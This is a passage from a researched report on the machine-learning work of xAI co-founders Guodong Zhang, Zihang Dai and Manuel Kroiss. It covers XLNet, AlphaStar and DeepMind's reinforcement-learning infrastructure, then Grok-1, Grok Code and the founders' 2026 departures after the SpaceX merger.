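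For example, the model might predict the four words "banks cut interest rates" in the order 3, 2, 4, 1. It first predicts word 3, "interest", without using any of the other words. It then predicts word 2, "cut", given that "interest" comes directly after it. Next it predicts word 4, "rates", from "cut interest", and finally word 1, "banks", from "cut interest rates". The second and fourth predictions use only words to the right, which a left-to-right model cannot do.

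An ordinary transformer can't be trained this way. After the second step, it has read "cut" and "interest". The next target in this order is word 4, but in the order 3, 2, 1, 4 it would be word 1. The states of the words already read are the same in both cases, so the model would give the same probabilities for word 4 as for word 1, although "rates" fits the first and "banks" the second. Left-to-right models don't have this problem because their target is always the next word.

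The model therefore needs as input the position it is predicting. The state at position 4 must leave out "rates" while the model predicts that word, or it would contain the answer, but it must include "rates" when the model later predicts "banks". A single state can't do both, so XLNet gives every position two states, which form two streams through the network. The content state includes the word. The query state includes the position but not the word, and the model uses this state to make its prediction.

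| Step | Word to predict | Words the query state can use | Words the content state can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, "interest" | none | interest |
| 2 | 2, "cut" | interest | cut, interest |
| 3 | 4, "rates" | cut, interest | cut, interest, rates |
| 4 | 1, "banks" | cut, interest, rates | all four |

Both streams use the same weights and get their information about other words from content states. At the first layer, the content state is the list of numbers for the word, while the query state is a learned list that is the same at every position. After pretraining, developers can discard the query stream and use the rest as a normal transformer. XLNet also adopted stored states and relative positions from Transformer-XL, so in the example the model could use the previous segment even at step 1.

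The first predictions in an order are very hard, since almost any word could be word 3 when no other words are visible. They slowed training so much that Yang and colleagues had XLNet predict only the last words in each order. In the four-word example, that might leave only the prediction of "banks". The largest model predicted about 17% of the words in each pass, close to BERT's 15%.

### How much of XLNet's gain came from the method

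The first comparison with BERT was fair because Yang and colleagues trained a large XLNet on the same data as BERT (books and Wikipedia), with almost the same settings. XLNet did better on all 11 tasks, even though they compared it with the best result from three versions of BERT on each task.

They also trained XLNet on much more text, about 33 billion word fragments instead of 3.9 billion. This run took 5.5 days on 512 Google TPU chips and processed 16 times as many passages as the original BERT's training. Its results were far better, but they can't show how much the random orders helped. RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model, is a useful check because it kept BERT's masked words and mainly added data and training.

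The table gives percentage scores on four tests. In SQuAD 2.0, the model must answer a question from a passage or recognise that the passage contains no answer. In MNLI and RTE, it must judge whether one text follows from another, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

| Test | BERT, original data | XLNet, original data | RoBERTa, more data | XLNet, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
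| MNLI | 87.3 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| RTE | 74.0 | 81.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 97.0 |

On all four tests, training BERT's method longer and on more data improved scores more than switching to XLNet on the original data. On SQuAD 2.0, the gains were 3.9 and 2.3 points respectively. With more data, XLNet's lead over RoBERTa shrank to about a point or less, and XLNet trailed slightly on RTE. The objection that scale explained much of XLNet's success is therefore right, although the method also made a real difference.

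Part of that difference came from Transformer-XL rather than the random orders. In tests with smaller models, BERT scored 76.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a Transformer-XL trained to predict masked words, as BERT was, scored 79.6, and XLNet scored 81.3. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without changing the order of prediction. On RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese school students, the share was less than half.

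### Efficient and hybrid designs at Google

Dai's next papers were about getting more out of the same amount of computation. In *Funnel-Transformer*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2020) observed that a model deciding whether a review is positive needs only one answer for the whole text, so keeping a separate state for every word through every layer is wasteful. Their network merges neighbouring states in pairs after each block of layers and uses the saved computation for more layers. Six layers at full length, six at half and six at a quarter need about as much computation as 10.5 full-length layers. This 18-layer network averaged 85.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, while a standard 12-layer transformer averaged 84.4 and needed more computation.

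Merging loses detail, and the largest version was slightly worse than a standard transformer at picking out exact answers in a passage. The network also depended on Transformer-XL's relative positions. Dai and Lai suspected that merging blurs the original position codes, which are added only at the first layer, while relative positions are used at every layer.

*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to images. Image networks had long relied on convolution, which combines each point with its neighbours using weights that depend only on their relative positions. Convolution learns well from limited data, while attention benefits more from very large datasets. *CoAtNet* combined the two by adding a learned number for each distance to the attention score, much like the fourth term in Transformer-XL's formula. It also used plain convolution in the early layers and attention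 in the later ones. After pretraining on 13 million images, the network classified 88.56% of ImageNet photographs correctly, matching a large transformer trained on 300 million.

Zihang Dai's page on the bibliography site dblp also lists *Transformer Quality in Linear Time*, a 2022 paper on the computation needed to process long texts. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a text requires about four times as much computation for attention. "Linear time" means that the computation only doubles when the length does.

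### What current models kept

Relative position has lasted best of the ideas in these papers. Most openly released language models now use rotary position embeddings, a 2021 method that rotates the numbers for each word by an angle proportional to its position. How well two words match then depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between the words. The formula differs from Transformer-XL's, and the general idea is older than both methods, so Dai and Yang deserve only part of the credit.

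Storing the results for text already read is also standard, because a chatbot would otherwise have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. But most developers no longer carry states from one training segment to the next. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a survey, groups Transformer-XL with models similar in spirit to recurrent networks. Better chips and faster ways of computing attention have since made it practical to train on windows of many thousands of words, which removes most of the need to carry states between segments.

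Mainstream chatbots did not end up using XLNet's random prediction orders. In 2020, left-to-right models such as GPT-3 could, with enough data and computing power, handle the tasks for which BERT and XLNet had needed context from both directions. Left-to-right prediction is simpler and needs no second stream. The model also learns from every word in a passage instead of one in six, and it trains in the same order in which it will later write. Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in 2024, combines left-to-right prediction with rotary embeddings.

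The extra softmaxes also fell out of use. They were slow, and the bottleneck is much wider now that large models use lists of several thousand numbers, compared with a few hundred in the 2017 experiments. Predicting words in any order has had a modest revival in diffusion language models, which start with a passage whose words are hidden and fill them in over several rounds.

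## Manuel Kroiss's work on reinforcement learning systems at DeepMind

Kroiss worked on software that produces training data for reinforcement learning, stores it and delivers it to the machines that learn from it. Most of this data doesn't exist until the system acts, whereas Zhang and Dai mostly trained networks on existing text and images.

Less is publicly known about Kroiss's career than about Zhang's or Dai's. Fortune (2023) noted in a list of xAI's staff that he had worked at Google and DeepMind. Four papers from 2019 to 2021 give his affiliation as DeepMind, but not his job title or the dates he joined and left. 量子位 describes the other two founders' university degrees but not his.

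### How AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II

The best-known project Kroiss worked on is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and builds an army to destroy the opponent's buildings. Both players act at the same time and see only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10²⁶. A game takes thousands of actions, and the main reward came only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

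An agent that starts with random actions would almost never win such a game, so training began with imitation. The network learned to predict the actions of players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. It then trained on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning could then improve on the human games, but it also risked narrowing the agent's strategies. Suppose an agent already fights well with ground units. When it tries aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it can learn whether aircraft would have been better. To prevent this, the team penalized the agent for straying far from the imitation network's choices. In some games they also rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game.

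Human data made agents much stronger in the team's smaller-scale tests. On the rating scale used, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "elite" built-in bot scores 603. An agent trained without human data reached 149. One that started from the imitation network reached 1,020, and adding the penalty and the human strategies raised the rating to 1,540.

### A league of opponents

An agent that plays only against its current self can keep beating its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones, so it ends up repeating the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the project, compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where the agent learns to play rock, switches to paper to beat rock, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock.

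The team therefore saved frozen copies of the agents during training and used them as opponents, in what they called a league. The main agents, which were meant to play people eventually, played about a third of their games against themselves and most of the rest against these past players. They met difficult opponents more often, because an opponent they had a chance *x* of beating was chosen with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* puts more emphasis on the hardest ones. With *p* = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

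The league also included exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters played against the main agents, and league exploiters played against all agents in the league. An exploiter didn't have to play well overall. A surprise attack in the first few minutes was useful if it beat the main agents, because they then had to learn a defence. The team regularly reset exploiters to the imitation network so that they would find new weaknesses. In the smaller-scale tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

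The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. StarCraft II has three races, each with different units and buildings, and the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race.

### Tests against people

AlphaStar used anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service, to play against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The service assigned the opponents and maps. The table shows the results of the final version.

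| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues. AlphaStar was still not the best player in the world. Of the about 90,000 people compared on the European server, roughly 60 ranked above its Protoss agent and 200 above its Zerg agent. Vinyals and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not measured how easily people could exploit AlphaStar's weaknesses over repeated games. They had to stop testing an earlier version after 50 games because its anonymity had been compromised.

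### Objections about speed and fairness

StarCraft rewards speed as well as good decisions, so a computer could win by doing things that are physically impossible for people. Earlier StarCraft bots had performed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once. The same objection applied to a preliminary version of AlphaStar, which won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018. It did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had looser limits on its actions. One of the professionals, Dario Wünsch, was not playing his usual race. The other, Grzegorz Komincz, won a later game against a prototype that did use a camera.

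For the 2019 tests, the team made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions every five seconds. One AlphaStar action can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the limit allowed up to 792 counted actions per minute. AlphaStar took about 0.11 seconds to act on what it observed. It could react later than that because it decided in advance when to look again, on average 0.37 seconds ahead.

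AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than people did (183 to 211, depending on the race, compared with 165 to 205), but its peaks were much lower (571 to 823, compared with 873 to 4,166). The strongest evidence that it didn't depend on speed comes from an experiment that varied the number of actions allowed. Halving the limit barely changed the agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, and doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that faster agents spend more of their training on refining small manoeuvres than on learning new strategies.

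A computer's advantage in precision is harder to dismiss, because a limit on the number of actions doesn't stop it from carrying out a series of unrelated actions without a misplaced click. AlphaStar could also select groups of units more flexibly than people can. Wünsch wrote that its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and he judged the conditions fair. But he was a co-author of the paper, and the other two professionals quoted in DeepMind's post had also advised the project. The paper acknowledges that there is no universally accepted standard of fairness for such matches. AlphaStar clearly played at a very high level, but the ratings can't show how much of that came from better decisions.

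### Kroiss's part in AlphaStar

Kroiss is one of 20 contributors listed as equal among the paper's 42 authors. The paper also lists him among those who designed and built AlphaStar, but doesn't specify what he did. His next three papers are all about infrastructure for reinforcement learning, so he probably worked on AlphaStar's infrastructure too.

Three of Kroiss's coauthors on the paper, Igor Babuschkin, Toby Pohlen and Yuhuai Wu, were on Fortune's list of xAI staff. David Silver, who led AlphaStar with Oriol Vinyals, started the London company Ineffable Intelligence in 2026 and recruited three more AlphaStar authors as cofounders, Fortune (2026) reported.

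### Actors and learners

A game like StarCraft runs on ordinary processors, while a neural network runs best on specialized chips that process large batches at once. If one machine alternated between playing and learning, its specialized chips would sit idle during the games. Large reinforcement learning systems therefore split the work between actors, which play and record what happens, and learners, which use the recordings to update the network's weights.

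For each of its 12 agents, AlphaStar ran 16,000 matches at once on about 150 processors with 28 cores each. The actors used 128 cores of Google's TPU chips to choose moves, and sent recordings of the matches to a learner that used another 128 cores. The learner processed about 50,000 steps of play per second, used each recording twice, and updated the agent's weights on batches of 512 sequences. The actors fetched a new copy of the weights every ten seconds.

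Because of this arrangement, the learner always trains on experience from a slightly outdated agent. An action that was a good choice for the old agent may be one that the current agent rarely takes. AlphaStar partly corrected for this by multiplying an action's effect on the weights by

min(1, current probability of the action ÷ its probability when the actor chose it).

Suppose an actor attacked when the probability of attacking was 20%. If the current network gives attacking a 10% probability, the action counts half as much. If the current network gives it 40%, the ratio is 2, but the cap reduces it to 1. Without the cap, a few actions with very large ratios could dominate an update.

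### Reverb and Launchpad

*Reverb* (Cassirer, Barth-Maron et al., 2021) describes a system that stores experience as it passes from actors to learners. Kroiss is the last of the paper's seven authors. Actors insert stretches of play as items in a table, and learners sample from it. Researchers can set Reverb to return the oldest items first, choose items at random, or favour high-priority items, such as those the network predicted badly.

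Reverb saves space by storing consecutive steps together and compressing them, since one frame of a video game usually looks much like the next. For Atari games, this reduced the size of the data by up to 90%. Items can also share data. If a learner trains on overlapping stretches of three steps, such as 1–3 and 2–4, Reverb can store the two shared steps once.

Reverb also controls how often learners reuse experience. If learners are too fast for the actors, they train repeatedly on the same old games, and if they are too slow, much of the experience goes unused. With a target of two samples per item, 1,000 new items allow about 2,000 samples. Reverb makes the learners wait when they get too far ahead of this ratio and the actors wait when the learners fall behind.

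In tests with up to 200 machines, one Reverb server accepted about 60,000 items per second and delivered about 600,000, up to a limit of 11 gigabytes per second in either direction. Items of 400 kilobytes reach the data limit first, at about 27,500 per second. Adding more machines than the server could handle didn't slow it down. Cassirer and colleagues warned that the exact figures depend on their test setup, which used random numbers that don't compress well. They suspected that the network caused the data limit, so Reverb could probably move more data on a faster network.

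A system like this may have thousands of programs running on different machines, and each needs a way to find the others. Launchpad lets a researcher describe the whole arrangement in one place. Its paper, *Launchpad* (Yang, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021), lists Kroiss sixth of eight authors and represents a distributed program as a graph. Each node is a service, such as an actor, a learner or a Reverb server, and each connection shows which service can call which.

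For example, a researcher might add a storage node and receive a handle, a reference to a service that doesn't exist yet. Passing the handle to 100 actor nodes and a learner node connects them all to the storage. Launchpad assigns the real network addresses only when the program starts, so the same program can run on a laptop or a cluster, but the public version could only start programs on a single machine. Once a program is running, its parts communicate directly, so Launchpad adds no delay. Launchpad is meant to save researchers' time, and the paper doesn't claim that it speeds up training.

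### Podracer and the path of one batch

Kroiss's role is clearest in *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Kroiss et al., 2021), where he is one of three equal contributors among eight authors. The paper describes two ways to keep TPUs busy, called Anakin and Sebulba. Anakin runs the game on the TPU, so nothing has to move between processors, but this only works for games written in JAX, a programming library that can compile code for these chips. Sebulba works with any game. It runs the games on the ordinary processor of a machine with eight TPU cores and divides those cores between acting and learning.

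For example, two cores might act while six learn, a ratio the team often found convenient for simple agents. If the processor runs 120 copies of an Atari game, it sends all 120 screens to an actor core, which chooses 120 actions in one pass through the network. While the processor advances those games, the actor core chooses actions for another set.

After 60 steps, the actor core holds 120 recordings, with 7,200 steps in total. It splits them into six groups of 20 and sends one group directly to each learner core over the fast connections between TPU cores. The ordinary processor receives only the data's location. Each learner core calculates how its 20 recordings would change the weights, the six cores average their results, and all make the same update. They then send the new weights to the actor cores, which use them to choose their next actions.

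To use more machines, a developer copies this arrangement and averages the updates across the copies. The table shows some of the speeds and costs that Hessel and colleagues reported.

| Task | Design | TPU cores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid games, small networks | Anakin | 8 | 5 million steps per second |
| Discovering a new learning rule | Anakin | 16 | Over 3 million steps per second; about $100 for 24 hours |
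| Atari, large batches | Sebulba | 8 | 200,000 frames per second |
| Atari, large batches | Sebulba | 2,048 | 43 million frames per second |
| Atari, agent that plans ahead | Sebulba | 16 | 200 million frames in 9 hours for about $40 |

At 43 million frames per second, an agent learned to play Pong in less than a minute. Sebulba scaled well, running about 215 times as fast on 256 times as many cores. But processing more frames per second doesn't always speed up learning. Hessel and colleagues found that larger batches, if used carelessly, could make an agent learn much less from each frame. This resembles Zhang's critical batch size, beyond which extra examples save little time. Hessel's team suggested using larger networks instead, which also kept the chips busy and improved learning from the same number of frames.

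### The same problem in language models

Language models learn in a similar way to AlphaStar, first from what people have written and then, through reinforcement learning, from the results of their own attempts. Developers often also penalize a model for moving too far from the original model. They have to produce a huge number of attempts without leaving expensive chips idle, which is harder with AI agents because some tasks take much longer than others.

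Suppose a developer starts 64 attempts at a coding task, each on its own machine, and 63 take five minutes while one takes an hour. If the learner waits for them all, the machines are idle about 90% of the time. Starting a new attempt as soon as a machine is free avoids this, but the learner may have changed the weights many times before the longest attempt finishes. The developer must then correct for outdated experience, as AlphaStar's team did, or throw some of it away.

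Forecasting agents would have the same difficulty, since one question may need two searches and another may need 50. Training them on replayed history also requires an archive that can handle searches from many agents at once. Kroiss's experience is directly relevant, but the networks in his DeepMind papers were small by current standards. AlphaStar had 139 million weights. At two bytes per weight and the 11 gigabytes per second measured in the Reverb tests, sending a copy would take about 0.03 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a model with 100 billion weights.

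## What the three founders did at xAI, and how they left

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss were among the 12 men listed on xAI's website on 12 July 2023, when Musk announced the company. Fortune (2023) reported that most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. The 12 also included Kroiss's AlphaStar colleagues Igor Babuschkin, Toby Pohlen and Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, as well as Jimmy Ba, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the Adam optimizer and taught at the University of Toronto while Zhang studied there.

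Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk forms xAI, his answer to OpenAI and probably ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the list, and the other names on it were Musk, Christian Szegedy, Ross Nordeen, Kyle Kosic and Greg Yang. Later reports give xAI 12 or 11 co-founders, depending on whether they count Musk.

The list gave no job titles. In November 2023 Fortune described Zhang as a member of the technical staff and founding team. Several other employees were also members of the technical staff, a title that reveals little about what any of them did.

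### Grok-1

After the July announcement, xAI trained a prototype called Grok-0, with 33 billion weights. The company finished pretraining Grok-1 in October and presented it on 3 November in *Announcing Grok* (2023). It published the model's weights the following March. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) gives their number as 314 billion, which is more than 2,000 times as many as AlphaStar had.

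Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that some of its layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each fragment of text. Grok-1 uses a quarter of its weights at a time, or about 79 billion. It therefore has nearly ten times as many weights as Grok-0 but needs only about 2.4 times as much computation per fragment. All the weights must still be kept in memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next fragment. At two bytes per weight, they take up 628 gigabytes.

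The table shows percentage scores from xAI's announcement. GSM8k and MATH contain school mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

| Test | Grok-0 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| MMLU | 65.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 86.4 |
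| HumanEval | 39.7 | 29.9 | 48.1 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH | 15.7 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 23.9 | no score | 42.5 |
| Hungarian school exam | 37 | no score | 41 | 59 | 55 | 68 |

Grok-1 scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4 on every test. That was fast progress for a company that had announced its plans less than four months earlier. According to xAI, Grok-0 had come close to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, using half the training resources.

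Every test in the table but the last was on the web, so xAI could not rule out that its training text included the answers. Its staff therefore also graded the models by hand on the last one, the 2023 Hungarian high school finals in mathematics, which came out after xAI had collected its data. Grok-1 scored 25 points below Claude 2 on GSM8k but four points above it on the exam. The method is sound, but a single exam graded by the maker of one of the models is weak evidence for the ranking.

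### Training on thousands of chips

xAI wrote its own training software, using the programming language Rust and the JAX library for which Kroiss and his DeepMind colleagues had designed Anakin. The announcement compares a training run to a freight train, in which one derailed car drags the rest off the tracks. All the chips have to finish each step together, so a single faulty one can stop the run.

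If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 failed once every five years on average, the cluster would have five or six failures a day. If each failure stopped training for an hour, the company would lose almost a quarter of its computing time. If software found the fault and restarted the run within five minutes, the loss would be about 2%. xAI's systems were meant to detect every type of failure immediately and handle it automatically.

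The work drew on subjects all three founders knew well. Using more chips in one run usually means larger batches, which Zhang studied at Toronto. One of xAI's stated research directions, retrieving information from long texts, was close to Dai's work on Transformer-XL. But xAI signed the announcement as a team and did not credit any part of Grok-1 to an individual.

### Who led pretraining

Reports name both Zhang and Kroiss as leaders of pretraining. 量子位 credits Zhang with a leading part in pretraining Grok and says that Kroiss was also responsible for pretraining at some point. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) says that Kroiss "led the pretraining team". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* calls Zhang the head of pretraining in its account of the March 2026 departures, although Musk had moved him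 to another team by then.

None of these reports gives dates for the job, so the two men may have shared it or held it one after the other. Either way, the job was central because every later stage of training builds on the pretrained model. Mistakes would also have been expensive, given the size of xAI's supercomputer, Colossus, which has more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Next Web.

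Dai's role is much less clear. Il Sole 24 Ore describes him as one of the most senior members of the technical staff, and 量子位 counts him among the core team behind Grok but doesn't name a project. Given his earlier research, he probably worked on model design or pretraining, but no xAI publication confirms it.

Zhang rose furthest in the company. In a November 2025 organization chart, The Information listed him and Tony Wu among xAI's most important figures and noted that Musk had promoted both that year.

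### Grok Code

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, according to Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an analysis from the research firm Sacra. On 28 August it released a model specifically for programming, which it described in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025). The company built this model from scratch with a new architecture and pretrained it on a collection with a large share of programming material.

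xAI built Grok Code Fast 1 for coding agents. An agent fixing a bug might search the code, open a file, change it, run the tests and read the error message, then repeat this several times. The model has to respond at every step, so delays add up. Over 40 steps, a model that takes 15 seconds per step needs ten minutes, while one that takes five seconds needs a little over three. xAI's engineers used coding agents heavily and found the existing models frustratingly slow.

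The model was also cheap. The Decoder's *X.AI just launched its first code model named Grok Code Fast 1* reported prices of $0.20 per million tokens (text fragments) read and $1.50 per million written. If each of those 40 steps involves reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000, the job costs $0.46. Developers could try the model free for a limited time through partners such as GitHub Copilot and the AI coding tool Cursor.

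It is harder to judge how good the model was, because xAI released only one result, a score of 70.8% on SWE-Bench, which measures how often a model can fix real bugs in existing software. xAI chose that score itself and published no comparison with rival models, so we can't tell how the model ranked or how well it handled long jobs in a company's own code.

Zhang and Kroiss developed coding models together at xAI, according to 量子位, and 东方财富网 reports that Zhang ran Grok Code. A Business Insider report, preserved in 1001rss' *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, mentions "Guodong Zhang, and Manuel Kroiss, who led Grok Code", which could mean that Kroiss led it alone or that both did. Who led Grok Code matters because the coding product later became the main reported reason for Zhang's exit.

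### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX paid entirely in its own stock, so xAI's shareholders, including any founders who still held shares, became SpaceX shareholders. xAI had merged with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025.

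Musk's stated reason was that power supplies on Earth could not meet the demand from AI, while satellites with near-constant sunlight could run data centers in space. Fortune (2026) called the idea unproven and largely theoretical. Asplund points to another, more immediate benefit. SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, after which xAI's investors could turn their holdings into cash.

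xAI was far behind its competitors at the time. In January, Grok's website received about 3.4% of visits to AI chatbot sites, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini, according to figures in RTÉ's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO*. These figures leave out people who used Grok inside X.

### The February reorganization

Wu and Ba resigned in the week after the merger. On 11 February Musk told staff that xAI would have four main divisions, and the company published a video of the meeting. RTÉ lists the head of each division. Aman Madaan was to lead the main Grok model and its voice product, and Pohlen got Macrohard, a project to build agents that could do a company's office work. Kroiss took over coding models and machine learning infrastructure. Zhang took over Imagine, which generates images and video. RTÉ does not list a post for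 Dai.

Kroiss's new job closely matched his background. Zhang's was further from his research on training, though he had worked on computer vision as a student. Zhang's standing in the company still appeared to be rising. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), an organization chart dated 27 February, listed him and Pohlen among those with bigger roles after the merger.

Imagine was successful and controversial. At the February meeting, executives claimed that xAI had produced six times as many images as Nano Banana, Google's popular image generator. That figure measures use, not quality. In late 2025, sexual images of real people, made with Grok without their consent, flooded X, and some allegedly showed children. Fortune (2026) reported that governments around the world scrutinized the chatbot, and that xAI said it had blocked such images after some delay. The problem began before the reorganization,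 and the reports don't establish what part, if any, Zhang had in the product then.

At the same meeting, executives called coding a priority. Musk predicted that Grok Code would be "state of the art" within two to three months, which gave Kroiss until about the middle of May.

### The departures in March

Neither Kroiss nor Zhang stayed that long. On Thursday 12 March, Zhang announced on X that he had left the company. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, also left, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Dai had left earlier that week. On 25 March, Business Insider reported that Kroiss had told people he was leaving. Nordeen left two days later, according to AI News' *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026).

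Musk was then the only one of the original 12 still at xAI. Eight of the other 11 had left in less than ten weeks.

| Co-founder | Exit in 2026 | What reports add |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Yang | 20 January | Lyme disease; stayed on as an informal adviser |
| Tony Wu | 10 February | Announced his resignation on social media |
| Jimmy Ba | Within a day of Wu | Reported tension over demands for better models |
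| Toby Pohlen | About 27 February | Had led Macrohard for 16 days |
| Zihang Dai | Week of 9 March | No reason reported |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March | Reported blame for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | Reported 25 March | Had told people he was leaving |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

### Musk's explanation

Musk gave two explanations that don't fit together very well. The first was, in effect, that xAI had outgrown some of the people who built it. In February he told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He also wrote on X that xAI's structure had to change as it grew, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", as quoted by Futurism.

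Musk was harsher in his post of 12 March, writing that xAI was "not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". He compared this with a similar process at Tesla. If the foundations were bad, the early stage had also gone wrong, and Musk ran the company throughout that stage.

At a conference around that time, Musk also admitted that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and said that xAI aimed to catch up by the middle of 2026, The Decoder reported. The Next Web wrote that Musk had said the coding tools simply did not work, but it doesn't quote him, and the post of 12 March doesn't mention coding.

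### Reports about the coding product

The Financial Times gives the most detailed account of Zhang's exit. Two people familiar with the decision told the newspaper that Zhang had informed colleagues he was leaving after taking the blame for problems with the coding product. Musk had also relieved him of his main duties. *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026) summarizes the story for Reuters, which said SpaceX did not immediately respond to its request for comment. If the Financial Times account is right, Zhang resigned after losing his main duties.

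Musk had brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to review xAI's work, and they dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the same newspaper report, writes that the review focused on the quality of the training data. Poor data was one suspected cause of the delay in coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had spread quickly through the software industry, while xAI's product had won few paying users or corporate customers.

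Kroiss had been in charge of coding models for a month when Zhang left. The blame was therefore probably for work done before the reorganization, when Zhang worked on both pretraining and Grok Code. Someone in those jobs would normally have a large say in the training data. But a coding product also depends on reinforcement learning, the tools around the model and how the company sells it. The published accounts don't include Zhang's response, and they don't show who made which decisions or whether he had the staff and time to fix the data.

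The Financial Times reported Dai's exit in the same story, but neither Babu nor Il Sole 24 Ore gives a reason for it or connects him with the coding product.

### What staff and those who left said

Zhang publicly confirmed his departure, but the explanation about coding reached the press through other people. The reports of Kroiss's exit also give no reason from Kroiss. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* noted in February that none of the six co-founders who had left by then had shown any hostility. This is weak evidence that they were content, because people who hold shares in a company or hope to raise money for another have good reasons to be polite.

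Yang was the most open about his departure. He wrote that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but noticed symptoms only after he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Because his exit had a medical cause, a single explanation can't cover all 11 departures.

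Musk told staff in February that xAI was "not an easy place to work". Unnamed employees later told the Financial Times that the upheaval was damaging morale and that researchers were leaving because of burnout from Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands or because rivals had offered them more. Meta has reportedly offered leading researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web.

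The Next Web concludes that xAI's problems were organizational, since the company had plenty of money and computing power and still lost every co-founder. This is partly persuasive, because a researcher who leaves a well-funded laboratory with one of the largest training clusters in the world is probably not leaving to get more computing power. But the merger and the planned share sale also made it easier to leave, and an ambitious researcher may prefer to run a company, as at least two co-founders did. Zhang became chief executive of Epochal, and Babuschkin, who had left earlier, founded River AI.

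### Coding at xAI after they left

On the day Zhang announced his exit, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, and both reported directly to Musk. Recruiters also offered jobs to candidates xAI had rejected, often on better terms than before, and Musk apologized on X to those who had never got an interview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that Macrohard was on hold after Pohlen's exit.

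The company later bought Cursor outright and sold shares to the public. In July 2026 the AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor and promoted mainly for coding and agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a company chart showed the model ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several important benchmarks. By the company's own figures, Musk roughly met the target of catching up by mid-year.

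Grok 4.5's success doesn't show whether Zhang and Kroiss were to blame for the earlier delay, because SpaceXAI had new managers by July and had bought a company whose main business was coding tools. It is consistent with Musk's claim that xAI needed rebuilding, but also with the first team having lacked data and customers that only a product like Cursor could provide.

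## How Epochal was formed and whom it hired

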